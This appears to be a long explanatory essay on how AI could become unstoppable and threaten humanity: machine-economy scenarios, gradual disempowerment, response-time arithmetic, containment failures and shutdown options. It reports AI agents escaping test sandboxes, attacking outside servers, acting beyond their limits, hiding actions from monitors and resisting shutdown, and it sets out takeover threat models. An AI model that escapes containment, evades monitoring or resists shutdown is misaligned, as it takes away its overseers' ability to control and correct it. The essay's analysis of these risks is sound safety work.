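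Dependence on AI may not make a particular system prepotent, because people can depend on AI in general without depending on that system. They can replace a bad system with a better one, or gradually rebuild an alternative before switching anything off. Dependence becomes much more serious when all the available systems have the same fault, or when the people who know how to do without them have retired.

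Dependence on AI has no measure comparable to the persuasion and replication results. The number of people who use AI is a poor measure, because people can use something every day and still manage well without it. A better measure would be how long a hospital, a bank or a power grid could keep working with its AI switched off, and what harm would follow.

### An economy that nobody is in charge of

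Critch and Krueger's machine economy has no single developer, whereas the earlier scenarios each had a particular system or technology to blame. They imagine idealistic people setting up automated corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Other automated firms move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the first corporations with raw materials. Once all these firms can run the whole economy without human help, people lose their leverage over them.

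Critch and Krueger illustrate the danger of interacting programs with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms produced one of the most dramatic events in financial market history. None of the participants intended the crash, but it wasn't unstoppable, because people could still halt trading.

Critch (2021) tells the story in much more detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It starts with software that helps managers run their companies. The software is good enough to replace most of the managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin trading with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their human workers, who get generous retirement packages.

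At first people do well because the firms sell them a huge range of goods very cheaply, so nobody stops the firms. Regulators applying American antitrust law look for harm to consumers, and consumers are better off than ever. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. In one version, countries that regulate the firms strictly lose business to countries that don't, and so loosen their rules. When some people finally ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. The firms eventually use up things that people need but machines don't.

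Critch tells several versions to show how little the details matter. Engineers may lose their jobs before or after managers, and banks may automate or be bypassed by digital currencies, but competition pushes toward the same end in every version. He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who leads. Similarly, the process would continue if one company were shut down or fixed.

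The disaster in Critch's story happens partly because the firms' software doesn't faithfully serve anyone. The firms' real objectives are opaque sets of numbers left over from early training. If the software did faithfully serve each firm's shareholders, even completely automated and ruthlessly efficient firms would spend their profits on what the shareholders want, which presumably includes breathable air, so it isn't obvious why a disaster would follow.

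Shareholders may also gain from production while everyone shares the damage. Pollution poses the same problem, and governments have ways of dealing with it. The scenario therefore depends on governments failing to keep up, or on owners losing control of what they own.

It also depends on the firms being able to operate without any human labor. Critch has since listed the industries needed to create and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. If machines did 95% of the work in all of them, but only people could repair electrical transformers, those repair workers could halt the whole economy. The average rate of automation would therefore be a poor measure of prepotence. Prepotence depends on whether any essential job still needs a person, which the measurements of research, replication and persuasion don't cover.

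### Industrial dehumanization

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimated an 80% chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of 2029. AGI means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI and divided the other 85% between two kinds of extinction.

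| How extinction comes about | Critch's probability | When it becomes inevitable, in most cases | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first few AGI systems | 35% | By 2030 (28 of the 35 points) | Before 2040 |
| People survive that, then gradually cede the Earth to AGI | a further 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) | 2040 to 2050 |

He calls the gradual kind "extinction by industrial dehumanization". His 50% estimate covers only cases where humanity has avoided the early loss of control, which he gives a 65% chance. In those cases, he thinks the chance of extinction is 50/65, or about 77%.

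Industries that serve people but not machines, such as health care, agriculture, education and entertainment, would shrink, while industries that build and maintain machines would grow. Critch expects 1–10% of people to tolerate this change and gain power from it until they die too. He calls their attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as humanity's successors, and thinks it can come from selfishness, short-term thinking, hatred of humanity or love for an AI companion, among other things.

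The machine economy in ARCHES could come about without anyone wanting people gone. The possibility that some people would be content with that outcome is a significant addition. In that case, perfectly obedient AI wouldn't solve the problem, because it might be obeying those people. The economy would still become prepotent only when even they couldn't stop it.

Critch's figures are personal judgments, not outputs of a model. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. These conversations are some evidence, but people who seek out a well-known writer on extinction to discuss it may not be typical, and those who say machines ought to replace us may not help them do it. The great majority of people, including most of the rich and powerful, would presumably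 oppose extinction. For Critch to be right, they must fail to notice the danger in time, fail to agree on what to do, or lose their power to the minority first. He gives reasons to think this could happen, but they don't seem strong enough to support his figure of 77%.

His remedy is to build up the industries that care for people, so that they have the money and motive to lobby for humanity. He openly mentions that he had co-founded a health care company. He may well have founded it because he believes the argument, but the argument also favors his business.

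### Gradual disempowerment

David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, returned to the subject with Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper describes a loss of human influence that could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't run without people. People have influence when they vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because their work is needed.

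In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worthwhile to provide one, and because someone pays the customer to work. If AI replaces workers, most of the money no longer goes to them, and businesses have less reason to produce what they want.

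States have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this need helped make governments more responsive. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that killed its believers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading an ideology after people had abandoned it or it had destroyed them.

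Their early example of culture spreading through machines is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the stories ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behavior in a model from a different company. This did little harm, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it. According to the theory, it will become harder for people to notice and suppress patterns they dislike.

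The changes reinforce each other. People might try to protect their wages by voting, but companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments. Anyone who resists automation loses out to competitors who accept it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay comfortable but matter less and less, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to get food and other necessities because AI-run businesses can pay more for land and energy.

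Prosperity in the early years would not be a reliable sign that everything was going well. In a simplified model in the paper, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

Relative disempowerment isn't yet prepotence, because people may still own most of the capital or elect the governments that control the army. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, at which point it would amount to prepotence. They say this could plausibly lead to extinction, but they don't give probabilities as Critch does.

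### What economists and skeptics say

Some economic work supports part of this argument. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which isn't. In the model, as computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work and labor's share of GDP falls toward zero, though people may still do some supplementary work.

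If people do only supplementary work, they lose bargaining power, because a general strike would no longer hold back growth. But wages in Restrepo's model converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, not to zero. That value is measured by what the computing power could otherwise produce, so someone could be well paid only if their job would tie up a lot of valuable computing power. A shrinking share of a much larger economy may also be more than people have now. Labor's share could therefore go to zero without anybody starving, which is closer to relative than absolute disempowerment.

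Kulveit objected to this sort of modeling in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). He thinks economists let the numbers change but assume that society's basic structure stays the same, and that most of their models of a world after AGI are therefore irrelevant or misleading. He has a point about wages, which are only useful if people can keep what they earn and someone will sell them food. His objection is weaker against Restrepo's result about labor's share, which Kulveit's own argument depends on.

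Someone would own the machines. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* emphasizes that AI would make existing powers more effective and entrenched while giving society less incentive to care about people. A small group of owners might then use AI that isn't prepotent to rule everyone else, like the general with his army of obedient machines.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, is more hopeful. It argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that someone will receive the money from automation, so governments can redistribute it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes count for more when the state needs the voters. Both can be right for a while, because people would still have the legal right to vote after losing their jobs and could use it to protect themselves. But they would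 have to do so while the economy was still making them richer.

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows things down, such as protests, political movements and changes in what people think AI is for. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

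This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and organize, and give reasons why they might fail to. But their reasons are mostly about incentives, and Jedlička is right that incentives don't determine how political conflicts turn out. Throughout the history of technology, many people have refused to do what the market seemed to require.

He doesn't claim to show that the opposition would win. He proposes that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a "social singularity", an abrupt break in how society works, much as a rumor of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. If the break came early, people might stop the machines while the machines still depended on them. But it could also divide people so badly that they could no longer work together to stop anything.

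## Whether humans could stop such a system in time

By definition, nobody can stop a prepotent system. Anyone who objects that people could just switch it off must therefore mean either that no such system is possible or that people would switch it off before it became prepotent. It is hard to be confident that prepotence is impossible, because a system might achieve it in several ways. Whether people would act early enough is a more open question.

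Before deployment, the developers can leave the system switched off. After deployment, people can still stop a system that isn't prepotent yet, but by then it may have customers and copies, and its owners may be making money from it.

### The "just switch it off" objection

One reason for optimism is that owners could safely shut down or destroy nearly every machine in existence in 2020, as Critch and Krueger acknowledged that year. They treat pulling the plug as a special kind of instruction because it overrides any given by keyboard, mouse or voice. AI systems also still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. The automated mines, factories and power stations that could replace those people would be large, expensive and hard to hide. Building them would presumably take years and give people many chances to intervene, and only one intervention would have to succeed.

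Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this case from popular writing and call it the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "straightforward: don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centers, so it would have as much reason to preserve people as people have to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. They said it could take over only once the whole economy was automated, which they considered a long way off. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI system driving them extinct and turn off the computers. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though malicious use worries him more than superintelligence.

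In the reconstructed argument, people pass five checkpoints. They decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the economy completely, and whether to give the system access to weapons of mass destruction. If the system becomes a threat anyway, they can shut it down. The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at each checkpoint.

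Five checkpoints are reassuring only if people would fail at them for different reasons. To use invented numbers, if people had an independent 50% chance of stopping the system at each checkpoint, they would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of stopping it at one of them. But if they built the system because they had underestimated it, the same mistake would make them more willing to connect it to power stations and less prepared to shut it down. In the extreme case, where one mistake makes people fail at every checkpoint, five checkpoints would give them the same 50% chance as one.

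Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the checkpoints that come after someone builds a superintelligence. Such a system would, by definition, far exceed people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks through undiscovered software flaws, and keep backups in many places. It might also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. They see more promise in deciding not to build a superintelligence, but that requires people to recognize what they are about to build and cooperate to avoid building it. AI models have sometimes surprised their developers with new abilities, and tools for examining how a model works internally can produce plausible but wrong explanations. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined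 it.

Their criticism is fair if the system is already superintelligent. But people might automate the economy gradually, with much weaker systems, and could watch it happen. The most important checkpoints for prepotence may come during this process, and a division into "before superintelligence" and "after superintelligence" tends to hide them.

The argument concludes that people are able to prevent a catastrophe, but optimists also need to show that people would, since people often fail to do things they can do. To know whether they would, we need some idea of how long they would have and how long they would take to act.

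### How much time people would have

Suppose a process doubles in size every d days. Its size might be the number of copies of a program, or the share of the world's industry that runs without people. If people notice it at size s, and can stop it at any size up to K, the time they have is

W = d × log₂(K/s)

The logarithm is the number of times the process can double before it becomes too big to stop. If K is 1,000 times s, the process can double about ten times, which gives people about 10 days if it doubles daily and about 5 years if it doubles every six months.

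In that time, people have to confirm that the danger is real, decide what to do and do it. If these steps take R days, they succeed only if R is less than W, so they must notice the process before it reaches a size of K × 2^(−R/d). The table shows what this means if people need 30 days to respond.

| Doubling time | Time available if K is 1,000 times s | Largest size at which people can notice the process and still stop it |
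|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | About a billionth of K |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | About 5% of K |
| 30 days | 10 months | 50% of K |
| 6 months | 5 years | About 89% of K |

People could notice a process that doubles every six months very late and still have a month to respond. If it doubles daily, they will have a month only if they notice it almost as soon as it begins.

Better detection adds relatively little time. If people notice the process at half the size, they gain only one doubling, which is one day if it doubles daily. To get twenty doublings instead of ten, they would have to notice it at about a thousandth of the size at which they would otherwise have noticed it. Halving the growth rate would give them the same extra time. They could also prepare their response in advance, since each day cut from R is a day saved, however fast the process grows.

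Stopping most of the process may only delay it. If the number of copies of a program doubles daily and people destroy 99.9% of them, the rest can restore the original number in about ten days. The surviving copies may also be the hardest to find.

International decisions can take a long time even when they go well. Critch and Krueger give the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an example of successful coordination. Governments signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A process that doubled every six months would double 28 times in those 14 years, growing to about 270 million times its original size. Governments can move much faster in an emergency, but only once they agree that there is one.

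### What the calculation leaves out

A system can't keep doubling forever. A program that spreads by breaking into computers will run out of vulnerable ones, and automated factories have to wait for ore, chips and electricity. If growth stalls below K, people can take as long as they like to stop it. This is a good reason to doubt that a system could go from obscurity to world domination in a few days, especially if it has to build things.

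But a system could become dangerous without growing steadily. In Critch and Krueger's example, a machine learning manager that picks up someone else's published algorithm gains a decisive ability all at once. Nobody watching the system's size would see anything unusual beforehand, and there might be no time between the first warning and prepotence.

s and K can also depend on what the system does. A system that behaved normally while it spread would raise s, the size at which people notice it. One that took over backup generators, or made people unable to organize against it, would lower K. People can lower s by monitoring their computers and raise K by keeping essential services able to run without AI.

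The calculation is least useful when people depend on the process. The five-year figure assumes that people start trying to stop the process when they notice it. Critch's automated firms grow visibly, but people might not respond until the harm outweighed the benefit, and by then the firms could be close to K. A faster process would give people less time but probably also less reason to hesitate, since few would defend an AI system that was breaking into hospitals.

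### Delays in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that could take actions on computers, when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then used exposed passwords and other weaknesses to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

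The agents broke in between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's August technical report says that on July 20 the company identified its agents as the likely attackers. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the attack to work out who was responsible. A process that doubled daily would have grown 512 times larger by then. The agents weren't multiplying like that, and the attack was over within three days, so the delay did not allow them to take over anything on that scale. The delay still shows how long one of the best-equipped AI companies took to notice its own agents attacking someone else.

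On November 16, California sued OpenAI. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI failed to catch the attack itself and overlooked earlier warnings about agents escaping from its test environment. The state also claims that OpenAI acknowledged in its own investigation at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI rejects the allegations as the state presents them. Its spokesman said that it had added safeguards and published technical reports, and objected that the suit singles out one company for risks the whole field faces. No court has ruled on the state's claims. But according to OpenAI's timeline, the company detected the activity only after the attack had ended and Hugging Face had disclosed it.

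Other incidents were discovered long after they happened. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had presumably missed at least some of this activity at the time. Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior. Many of these may be trivial, but with so many to sort through, people could easily take a long time to reach a dangerous one.

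OpenAI acted far more quickly in September than in July. On September 20, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach the internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours. A process that doubled daily would grow by less than 8% in that time. The faster response is encouraging, but one agent is easier to deal with than hundreds, and OpenAI had spent the summer looking for this kind of problem.

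TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. American lawmakers were already pushing for AI kill switches at the time. The failure is not an argument against having them, but a law that requires a kill switch should also require regular tests in realistic conditions.

### Working out what is happening

Even when people notice trouble quickly, they may not know what caused it. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that someone he knew in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible. He said he was 98% certain that the incidents weren't cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK, investigators traced the aviation agency's failure to a router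 installation, the bank's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a shortage of network capacity.

It was sensible not to shut down the internet over this, but an early sign of a dangerous AI system could look very much like a faulty router. If authorities respond drastically to every such sign, they will cause a lot of needless damage and people will stop listening to them. If they wait until they are sure, they lose time they might need. Confirming the danger therefore takes up much of the response time, and better sensors may make confirmation slower by producing more false alarms.

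*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise in which RAND, an American policy research institute, explored this problem. In four sessions, participants acted as senior national security officials advising the US president during a global cyberattack. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. A strike against China, for example, would not stop an AI system that nobody in China controlled, and would make it harder for the American and Chinese governments to work together against it.

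About a week later in game time, according to RAND, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world. Many then thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. The designers of the exercise chose the delay and the extent of the spread, so the exercise doesn't show how likely either is. It does suggest that experienced people would find it hard to act before they knew who was attacking, and that the agents could spread while they investigated. Participants wanted faster ways to analyze AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan drawn up in advance.

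### The training pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, Axios reported in August 2026. After the September escape, it stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1.

The pauses show that a leading AI company will sometimes give up progress for safety, which Swoboda and colleagues had little reason to expect after no company joined the pause proposed in 2023. This is some evidence for the checkpoints argument. But OpenAI was responding to its own accidents, could choose when to restart, and lost only a few weeks. A pause to prevent prepotence might have to last for years, and competitors would have to join it.

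OpenAI used the second pause to look for more weaknesses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several ways to escape. They also moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with each other when they shouldn't have been able to. But OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that the agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". If that is right, the company's monitoring worked better than its containment, which at least gives people a chance to intervene after an escape.

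METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported on October 22 that their trial review earlier in the year had also found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's tests also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the flaw in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so users remained exposed for months after the fix existed. A response to a dangerous AI system could meet the same obstacle, since a fix protects people only once they install it.

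More incidents followed the pause. Hindustan Times reports that on November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI thought the behavior might have come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but wasn't sure. The incident suggests that a safety measure may itself have unexpected effects, so developers can't assume that each added safeguard helps.

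### Would stronger systems be as easy to contain?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, has called these events a "significant loss of control". He said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face, then returned and taken over a large part of OpenAI's own systems. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations uses "loss of control" for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That is a much lower standard than prepotence, because a company can lose control of its agents for a week and still be able to switch them off once it finds them.

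The agents in July had several weaknesses that a prepotent system would not have. They were running in OpenAI's own tests, on computers that people powered and could disconnect. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, and nothing in this account suggests that they were preparing to survive a shutdown. In some experiments, however, AI models have acted to avoid being shut down, so it would be unwise to assume that future systems will not try.

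How easily people stopped these agents is therefore weak evidence of how easily they could stop a much stronger system. The delay in noticing the agents seems more relevant, because it came partly from how people had organized their monitoring, and a stronger system would probably be better at hiding. The September response suggests that OpenAI learned from the experience. But we only know about the incidents that somebody noticed. If agents have done something similar without leaving obvious traces, the record overstates how quickly people catch such incidents.

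Nobody knows how quickly the systems will improve compared with the human response. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A botnet on that scale still wouldn't be prepotent if people could end it by turning off the power, though this would also shut down much else that runs on electricity.

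Vox also points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers, so shutting down one center would not stop them. If a rogue system copied itself to every server it could reach, people might have to shut down large parts of the internet to get rid of it.

### Last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways to respond to an AI system that has already spread around the world. He chose options that could have worldwide effects and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He assumes that the authorities have already concluded that the system poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, so the time needed to notice and confirm the danger has already passed.

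The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, each producing an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and the system's data centers might well have similar protection. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do except by setting one off.

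Disabling the system with electromagnetic pulses would also take many nuclear weapons. One explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take around 150. The attackers would have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and nobody knows how long. The pulses could destroy power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. An AI system with shielded robots or good backups could be damaged less than humanity. Vermeer considers the option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances, and even that assessment seems too favorable.

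Another option is to shut down the internet, which might stop copies of the system from spreading or coordinating. The internet depends on tens of thousands of separate networks exchanging information about where to send data. If the largest network providers all withdrew their routes at once, almost all of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those providers are outside the United States, and a capable AI system might get around them by using smaller networks.

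The American government would have a better chance of disrupting DNS. Twelve organizations operate the main DNS servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. About a day after these servers went offline, most attempts to look up a website by name would fail. But this would hinder people much more than a rogue system, which could store the numerical addresses and keep using them.

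Physically disconnecting the internet would be more reliable, but Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to do completely in time. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private connections and satellites. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. This would slow the system down but leave it on the computers it had already reached, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.

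The remaining option is to use other AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the system needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find copies of the system and delete them. These tools would do less damage than nuclear explosions, and the hunters could use whole data centers while the rogue system had to steal its computing power. But nobody has built them for this purpose. Tight restrictions might also cause a hunter to lose, and loosening them enough for it to win might leave people unable to control it.

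Vermeer suggests that people might combine the options, perhaps using AI tools first, then restricting the internet, with the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. But he concludes that existing technical measures are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread worldwide. He calls for more research and for governments to plan together before a crisis, and he stresses the importance of preventing such a system from spreading.

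Vermeer's analysis is strong evidence that nobody could easily shut down such a system at the last moment. It is weaker evidence about whether people could stop one earlier, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center. Local measures do far less damage, and people would want to use them first.

His study also doesn't show that a system which had spread worldwide would be prepotent. Several of the obstacles he describes exist because one country is acting alone. If all of humanity agreed to stop the system, foreign network providers would cooperate and no government would mistake the response for a nuclear attack. A system could therefore defeat anything the United States did by itself and still be stoppable in Critch and Krueger's sense. Governments could get closer to this cooperation by agreeing in advance who would disconnect what and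 how they would warn each other. Without an agreement, they would have to negotiate during the crisis, possibly without a working internet.

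## The conditions humans need to survive, and how industry could breach them

An unstoppable change to the Earth is deadly only if it deprives people of something they can't live without. Critch and Krueger list oxygen, liquid water, air and water free of poisons, low radiation, suitable pressure and temperature, and "highly complex digestible food sources". They give no figures, but physiologists know most of the limits fairly well.

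### What an unprotected person can withstand

| Condition | Usual level or need | What kills an unprotected person | What machines can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 21% of the air | Below about 6% at sea level, within minutes | No oxygen at all |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.04% of the air | About 10%, within minutes | 95%, on Mars |
| Air pressure | 101 kilopascals at sea level | Below about 6 kilopascals, when water boils at body temperature | From the vacuum of space to over 1,000 times sea-level pressure on the ocean floor |
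| Heat with humidity | Wet-bulb temperature rarely above 30 °C | Wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for several hours | Air at −40 to 85 °C, for ordinary industrial electronics |
| Radiation | 2 to 3 millisieverts a year | About 4,000 millisieverts at once kills half of people without treatment | Hundreds of times that dose, for specially hardened chips |
| Water | 2 to 3 liters a day | About three days without it | No water, though many factories use it |
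| Food | 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories a day | About two months without it | No food, but electricity or fuel |

People can adapt to some of these conditions. Tens of thousands live in La Rinconada, a Peruvian mining town about 5,100 meters above sea level, where each breath contains roughly half as much oxygen as on the coast. But nobody can adapt to drinking seawater, because the kidneys use more water to get rid of the salt than the seawater supplies.

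The limit for humid heat is much closer to ordinary weather than most of the other limits. Sweat cools the skin only when it evaporates, so the limit is given as a wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth. Once that reaches about 35 °C, the temperature of skin, even someone resting in the shade in front of a fan can't get rid of the roughly 100 watts of heat a body produces. This heat would warm a 70-kilogram person by about 1.5 °C an hour, so a few hours would be enough to kill. In laboratory tests, healthy young volunteers began to overheat in humid air at wet-bulb temperatures nearer 31 °C.

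The machine column somewhat overstates what any single machine can tolerate, because it combines machines built for different places. A Mars rover, for example, would soon fail on the ocean floor. Making machines also requires tighter conditions than running them. Chip factories need extremely pure water, filtered air and steady temperatures, and computers are harder to cool in a hot climate. But a factory can maintain these conditions indoors even when the air outside is poisonous, so AI systems running their own industry would have much less reason than people to protect the atmosphere.

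### From deadly places to extinction

Crews have lived continuously on the International Space Station since November 2000, surrounded by a vacuum that would kill them in minutes. Other people spend the winter at the South Pole, at around −60 °C. If nobody could survive outdoors anywhere on Earth, it would be an immense catastrophe, but people might still avoid extinction by keeping some indoor places livable.

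A breach would end the species only if it reached every refuge and lasted longer than the people inside could hold out. Michael Vermeer of RAND suggests in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A year's dry food for 5,000 people weighs only about 1,100 tonnes and is easy to store. Storing enough for a century is much harder, and eventually the survivors would have to grow their own.

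Growing food in a sealed shelter is difficult even with plenty of outside help. In 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed glass habitat in Arizona with its own farm. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. After 16 months, oxygen had fallen from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in.

Space stations and polar bases get their food and spare parts from the ordinary economy. Technology therefore widens the range of conditions people can survive only while they control enough industry to maintain it. If a machine economy took over the mines, power stations and factories, the survivors would have to run their shelters with far fewer resources than astronauts have. As people lost more of their industry, the range of conditions the species could survive would shrink toward what an unprotected person can survive.

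### The heat of industry

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that many ways of destroying the Earth play out over years and "don't happen like a car accident". Preventing them resembles ethics as much as safety, because many parties have to avoid ruining things for each other.

Waste heat is a good example because the physics is simple and every machine must produce it. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the energy that does useful work. A train's motion, for instance, becomes heat in its brakes, the rails and the air. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) work out what would happen to a planet whose inhabitants kept using more energy.

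Humans used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 20.5 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1,360 watts per square meter. Averaged over the globe, that is 340 watts per square meter, of which clouds, ice and the ground reflect about 30%. The Earth therefore absorbs around 121,000 terawatts. Human energy use adds less than 0.02% to this, and its direct warming effect is tiny compared with that of greenhouse gases.

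A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If industry adds an amount of heat Q to the absorbed sunlight F, the surface warms from its starting temperature T₀ by

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

If waste heat reached 10% of the absorbed sunlight, the formula gives about 7 °C of warming using the Earth's average surface temperature of about 288 kelvin (15 °C), or about 6 °C using 255 kelvin, the Earth's temperature as seen from space. Today's energy use would have to double 9.2 times to produce this much heat. That would take about 280 years at 2.3% annual growth, or a little over nine years if energy use doubled every year.

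Balbi and Lingam take several danger levels from earlier research. The table shows when waste heat would reach them.

| Warming before feedbacks | Possible result | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 9% | 9.0 | About 270 |
| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals | 18% | 10.0 | About 310 |
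| 42 °C | A "moist greenhouse", in which the Earth could lose much of its water | 72% | 12.1 | About 370 |

The warming would be easy to ignore until quite late. Waste heat would have warmed the Earth by less than 1 °C three doublings before it reached 10% of the absorbed sunlight. People would then have about 90 years left to respond if waste heat grew by 2.3% a year, but only three years if it doubled every year.

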